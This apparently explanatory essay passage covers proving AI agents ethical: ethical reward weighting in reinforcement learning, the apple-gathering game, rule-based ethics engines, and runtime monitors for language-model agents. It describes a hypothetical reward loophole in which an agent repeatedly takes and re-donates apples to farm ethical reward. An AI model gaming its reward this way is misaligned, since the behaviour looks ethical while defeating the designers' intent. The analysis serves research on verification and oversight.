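*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a similar result for an agent called ETHAN, which chooses among plans that a separate planner proposes. The proof shows that ETHAN picks a plan that violates an ethical principle only if all the other options are worse. It relies on the planner's labels, which list the principles each plan affects. If a label is missing, ETHAN can choose a harmful plan and the proved property will still hold.

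### More agents, more states

Three figures on the 5 × 5 grid can occupy at most 25³ = 15,625 combinations of squares. Each additional figure multiplies this maximum by 25, so it is about 244 million for six figures and 95 trillion for ten. Real agents also have memories and send messages, which multiply the number of possible states further.

Model checkers can reduce the number of combinations by treating identical agents as interchangeable. If all ten agents are alike, the checker only has to track how many stand on each square, which leaves about 131 million combinations. Agents that represent people with different values aren't interchangeable, so this method helps least with groups of such agents, which are also the hardest to align.

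*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) defines a rule as a set of good histories, where a history is a sequence of the agent's actions and observations. This definition does not require a grid or a fixed list of states. Verifying an agent means deciding whether its policy always produces histories in that set. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no method can answer questions of this kind for every possible program. A finite model avoids this difficulty by leaving out part of the world.

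### Making ethical behaviour optimal

Learning agents need a different approach, because they learn their rules by trial and error. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), many researchers add an ethical reward to the agent's other rewards, or treat ethics as a penalty or a constraint. The designer then has to decide how much weight to give the ethical reward.

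Suppose an agent earns 10 for taking an unsafe route and 7 for taking a safe one, and the unsafe route carries an ethical penalty of 1. If the penalty has weight w, the unsafe route is worth 10 − w, so the agent prefers the safe route when w is greater than 3. At exactly 3 the routes tie, and an agent that maximises its reward could take either.

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), show how to calculate such a weight in general. They call the method ethical embedding. Each step brings three rewards:

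- R₀ is for the agent's own goal.
- R_N is zero or negative and punishes violations of norms.
- R_E is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy actions.

V₀, V_N and V_E are the expected totals of these rewards under a policy. A policy is ethical if no other policy has a higher V_N or V_E. It is ethical-optimal if it also has the highest V₀ of all ethical policies. The agent learns from a single reward, R₀ + w · (R_N + R_E), and the aim is to find a w for which every policy that is optimal for this reward is ethical-optimal.

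Their theorem is that such a w exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite and at least one ethical policy exists. To see why, let π be an ethical-optimal policy, ρ an unethical one, and E = V_N + V_E. Then π beats ρ if

w > (V₀(ρ) − V₀(π)) / (E(π) − E(ρ)).

The divisor is positive because π has the highest possible V_N and V_E, and ρ falls short on at least one of them. For the two routes, the formula gives (10 − 7) / (0 − (−1)) = 3. A finite problem has a finite number of deterministic policies, so one of them has the highest threshold, and any w above it is large enough for all of them. With infinitely many policies, there might be no highest threshold. For example, one policy could gain 1 for a penalty of 0.1 (a threshold of 10), another could gain 1 for a penalty of 0.01 (a threshold of 100), and so on.

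The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the policies that are optimal for some value of w.
2. Among these, pick the ones with the highest V_N + V_E.
3. Find a w at which they beat all the others in every state.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried this on a game in which rubbish blocks an agent's way. The agent gets a reward of 20 at its goal and −1 elsewhere. It also gets an ethical reward of −10 for throwing the rubbish at another agent and 10 for putting it in the bin. The totals below are lower than the sum of these rewards because later rewards count for less.

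| Policy | V₀ | V_N | V_E | Optimal if w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Avoid the other agent but ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Put the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

They set w to 0.71, and the agent learned to use the bin.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes that the guarantee applies only once the agent has learned a policy close enough to the optimal one. A weight just above the threshold leaves little room for error. At 0.71, using the bin is worth 2.294 and ignoring it is worth 2.27, so an agent that falls about 1 per cent short of the optimum might never use the bin. With a weight of 1, the gap would be 24 per cent. But the researchers prefer a small weight, because a very large one can make an agent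 disregard its own goal and learn badly.

The theorem also doesn't cover training, during which the agent may throw rubbish at others many times before it learns not to. Some of the work in the 2024 review also requires behaviour to stay ethical during training.

### Several agents and several values

In a group, the weight w that an agent needs depends on what the others do. If their actions raise the reward of the unsafe route from 10 to 12, w must exceed 5 for the agent to choose the safe route. With a weight of 4, the agent would take the safe route before the change (7 against 6) and the unsafe one after it (7 against 8).

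Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, therefore look for a weight at which ethical behaviour is dominant, meaning it is best for each agent whatever the others do. They prove that such a weight exists if every agent has a policy that, whatever the other agents do, has the highest V_N and V_E and also has the highest V₀ of all ethical policies.

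These are strong conditions. When two robots meet in a corridor, keeping left avoids a collision only if the other robot also keeps to its own left. No policy is best against every choice the other might make, so the theorem doesn't apply. A norm that penalises keeping right could solve this, because keeping left would then be the ethical choice in every case.

To find the weight, the method works out each agent's best ethical policy. It then calculates the weight each agent needs when all the others follow their ethical policies, and gives every agent the largest of these weights. This works if the temptation to misbehave is greatest when everyone else behaves well. Suppose an agent earns 12 on the unsafe route when the others leave it empty and 10 when it is crowded. The method then correctly returns a weight above 5.

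But suppose an agent earns 12 on the unsafe route when the others use it too, perhaps because the police can't stop everyone, and 10 when they don't. The method would use only the 10 and might return a weight of 4. It would then be stable for everyone to take the safe route, but also for everyone to take the unsafe one, since each agent would earn 12 − 4 = 8 by staying on it and only 7 by switching. A sufficient weight still exists, but the method wouldn't find it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues state this limitation as a condition of their method.

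#### The apple game

The researchers tested the method in a game where two agents gather apples on a grid of 12 squares. Each agent needs ten apples to survive. When both reach for the same apple, the more efficient agent gets it. Agents can also put apples in a donation box or take them out. An agent with more than ten apples gets an ethical reward of 0.7 for each one it donates while there is room in the box. An agent that already has ten or more gets −1 for taking one out. After training, they ran each version of the game 50 times.

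| Version | Weight | Runs in which both survived | Gini index of the agents' apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | – | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box holds 1 apple | 2.2 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box holds 5 apples | 2.6 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box holds 15 apples | 1.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The improvement is large, but 50 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A proof should add to this evidence, but the theorem doesn't quite apply to the game, for two reasons.

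One problem is a loophole in the rewards. An agent with exactly ten apples can take one from the box, which violates the norm, and then donate it, which is praiseworthy. By repeating this, it collects more praise than an agent that respects the norm and has to stop donating when the box is full. So no policy has both the highest V_N and the highest V_E, but the theorem requires such a policy to exist.

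With the published rewards, the loophole does no harm. Each step's delay multiplies a reward by 0.8, so donating the apple is worth 0.8 · 0.7 = 0.56, which is less than the penalty of 1. But Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that any other positive reward for donating, such as 2.34, would produce the same ethical behaviour. With 2.34, each round trip would earn 0.8 · 2.34 − 1 = 0.87 in ethical reward, so the agent would probably spend its time taking apples it doesn't need and giving them back.

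The other reason is a simplification. Counting apples exactly would produce over 5 million states, so each agent knows only whether it has no apples, too few, exactly enough or a surplus, which leaves 18,432 states. But an agent with nine apples and one with three both count as having too few, though only the first will have enough after its next apple. The theorem assumes that the present state and the agents' actions determine the chances of each next state, which is no longer true when the states omit the exact counts.

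#### Ranked values

In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extend the approach to several ranked values. Their example is a self-driving vehicle whose values are safety, achievement (the vehicle's own objective) and comfort. The vehicle learns to behave differently depending on how these values are ranked. The researchers also measure how the amount of computation needed for the guarantee changes as the number of values increases.

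With several values, the weights depend on one another. Suppose safety ranks above comfort, comfort has a weight of 2, and the unsafe route is 2 points more comfortable than the safe one. Comfort then adds another 4 to the unsafe route's advantage, so the weight on safety must exceed 7 instead of 3. If a designer later raises the weight on comfort without also raising the weight on safety, the guarantee may no longer hold.

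### How ambiguity, conflict and change limit a proof

When a value is ambiguous, a property proved of the group may not express it. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) distinguish showing that a program follows its ethical rules from showing that the rules are right. For the second, they check the rules against scenarios where people agree on the answer.

One of their own programs shows why this is necessary. It controls a smart home and should evacuate people during a fire. It follows the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology under which an action may have bad side effects but may not use something bad as a means to something good. The designers gave "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and people's safety a value of 10. At night, people need light to find their way out, so turning on the lights counted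 as a bad means to a good end, and the program did not evacuate the house.

Dennis and Fisher argue that users could easily have approved this model, since each line looks sensible. The program's developers couldn't agree on a solution at first, but they now lean towards treating electricity use as a by-product of the lights rather than a means to anything. This change alone wouldn't repair the simplified model in their paper, at least if consequences without a listed value count as zero, because the principle also requires some intended consequence to be good. The model lists leaving the house as an intended consequence but gives it no value, and it doesn't list safety as intended.

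The property about people and the hole has a similar problem. In the printed formula, "always" applies only to the condition, not the whole statement, so a rescue is required only if the person is in danger at every moment from the start. Nobody is in danger at the start, so the formula would be true even of a robot that never rescued anyone. This is probably just a misplaced bracket, because the accompanying explanation, unlike the one for the reversed reciprocity formula, gives the intended meaning.

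When values conflict, it may be impossible to satisfy every requirement. Rodriguez Soto, Serramià Amorós and colleagues limit their guarantee in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* to cases where value-aligned behaviour is possible. If the single parents insist on their limit on requests and the older people's volunteers insist that the 85-year-old man can ask for help, no shared app can satisfy both. A model checker could at least detect this before anyone uses the app, so the two communities would know they have to negotiate.

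Another option is to prove that an agent always does the least bad thing. Dennis, Fisher and others did this for an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its rules rank harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The team checked every combination of four possible landing sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on an empty public road only if no empty field is available. But the proof depends on the ranking, so people who disagree about it will disagree about whether the aircraft did the right thing.

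When values change, an old proof remains valid only for the old values. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could recheck itself while running, using standard scenarios, and raise a warning if the learned values conflict with standard ethics. This would catch some learning errors. It would also produce warnings about people with unusual but legitimate values, and the scenarios can become outdated.

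A designer can prepare for some changes by proving a property for a range of numbers. In the two-route example, a weight of 6 keeps the safe route optimal as long as the unsafe one earns less than 13. A range doesn't help when people adopt a new value or give an old one a new meaning, because those changes require a new property.

### Trained networks

None of these proofs covers a trained neural network. The consequence engine and ETHAN follow rules that people wrote, and the apple-gathering agents learned with tables that list a number for each action in each state. With such a table, a model checker can examine the finished policy directly, as PRISM did with the robot, so nobody has to assume that the agent learned well.

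A network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers is much harder to examine. Researchers can prove narrow properties of small networks, such as that a slight change to an image won't change its classification. But Dennis and Fisher wrote in 2024 that formal verification of systems that learn their ethics purely from data may be beyond current capabilities, which leaves informal methods such as testing. The 2025 paper's condition that the learned policy be close enough to the optimal one is also hard to check for a network, because nobody knows the optimal policy in most realistic problems.

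If a program has also learned the reward, a proof may be about the wrong reward. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) point out that values specified by hand may be wrong too, which is why they want to learn them from people.

With language models, it is also hard to define the property to be proved. "No volunteer has more than five tasks" is easy to write in logic, but "no assistant pressures a member into helping" is not. The number of possible inputs is also enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 items. Designers of groups of language-model agents therefore have to rely mainly on tests and on ordinary programs that watch or restrict the agents from outside.

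### Monitoring a running system

A monitor is a program that tracks what a system does and reports or blocks violations of a property. It doesn't have to predict the agents' behaviour, so it works the same way whether the agents are simple scripts or language models.

Suppose uHelp's members set a limit of five tasks a week for each volunteer. A small program counts each volunteer's tasks, resets the count to zero every Monday, and accepts a new task only if the count is below five. The count can therefore never go above five, whatever messages the assistants exchange. This proof covers every behaviour of the program and is only a few lines long because the program is simple. The limit doesn't cover help that members arrange by telephone.

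It also doesn't guarantee that anyone gets help. If all the volunteers have reached five, the program will reject every request until Monday. Some properties can't be monitored exactly. A monitor can never establish that a request will go unanswered forever, because the answer might still come tomorrow, so the designer has to set a deadline. A record of events also can't show whether the app would have treated a request differently if a younger member had made it.

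In a group, a monitor's location affects what it can detect. Separate monitors inside each assistant would not detect that a volunteer is overloaded because all the assistants ask the same person. A central monitor would detect this, but it would also have to record who asks for help and how often, which some members will dislike.

The robot's consequence engine works as a monitor, removing bad actions before the robot can choose them, but it checks only one action ahead. The robot's first move to the corner breaks no rule, yet in many runs it leaves the second person out of reach. To prevent this, the engine would have to simulate whole sequences of moves, and it would soon have to examine as many states as a model checker does.

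### Is alignment a process?

Some researchers doubt that alignment can be proved. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers, 85 of them in full, and found that definitions of value alignment were varied, often shallow and sometimes missing. They define it as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents" in which both express abstract values and put them into practice in different settings, within the limits of human and machine reasoning, while balancing the conflicting demands of different groups.

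The review's definition of alignment, which has no end point, fits the evidence on changing values better than any definition that has one. But because the definition comes from themes that recur in the literature, it shows how researchers think about alignment and can't show what is provable. The review is also limited because one person did all the coding and the database search ended in November 2023.

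In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can list all the uses and outputs of a general-purpose model, so there is no "fully aligned end state" to reach by listing them. They also annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. In their view, researchers often reduce alignment to maximising a utility function, which separates values from the lives of the people who hold them. They worry that training and evaluating models with synthetic data and other models, instead of human annotators, could leave people with fewer ways to contest the result.

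The apple game supports part of this criticism. The ethical reward was given in advance, and the theorem concerns only how to weight it. People would have to judge whether a donation box and a reward of 0.7 represent beneficence, and no people took part. Nobody took part in the study of the robot on the grid either, where the "humans" were a few lines of code. Even when there is a proof, the people concerned still need to be asked, and more than once.

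Proofs can still be useful, because Ahmed and colleagues' argument is about every possible use of a general-purpose model, whereas a conditional proof rules out one specified failure under stated assumptions. The limit of five tasks a week holds even if the assistants are language models whose outputs nobody could list. It prevents the app from wearing out its most reliable volunteer, and members can see exactly what it covers, though it doesn't make the community fair.

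A proof of this kind can also hold after some changes in values. The argument about the count works for any limit, so if the members vote next year to lower the limit from five to four, an engineer only has to change one number from the following Monday. If they decide instead that an hour of driving should count for more than a phone call, the program will have to add up hours, and someone will have to ask the volunteers how many hours are too many.
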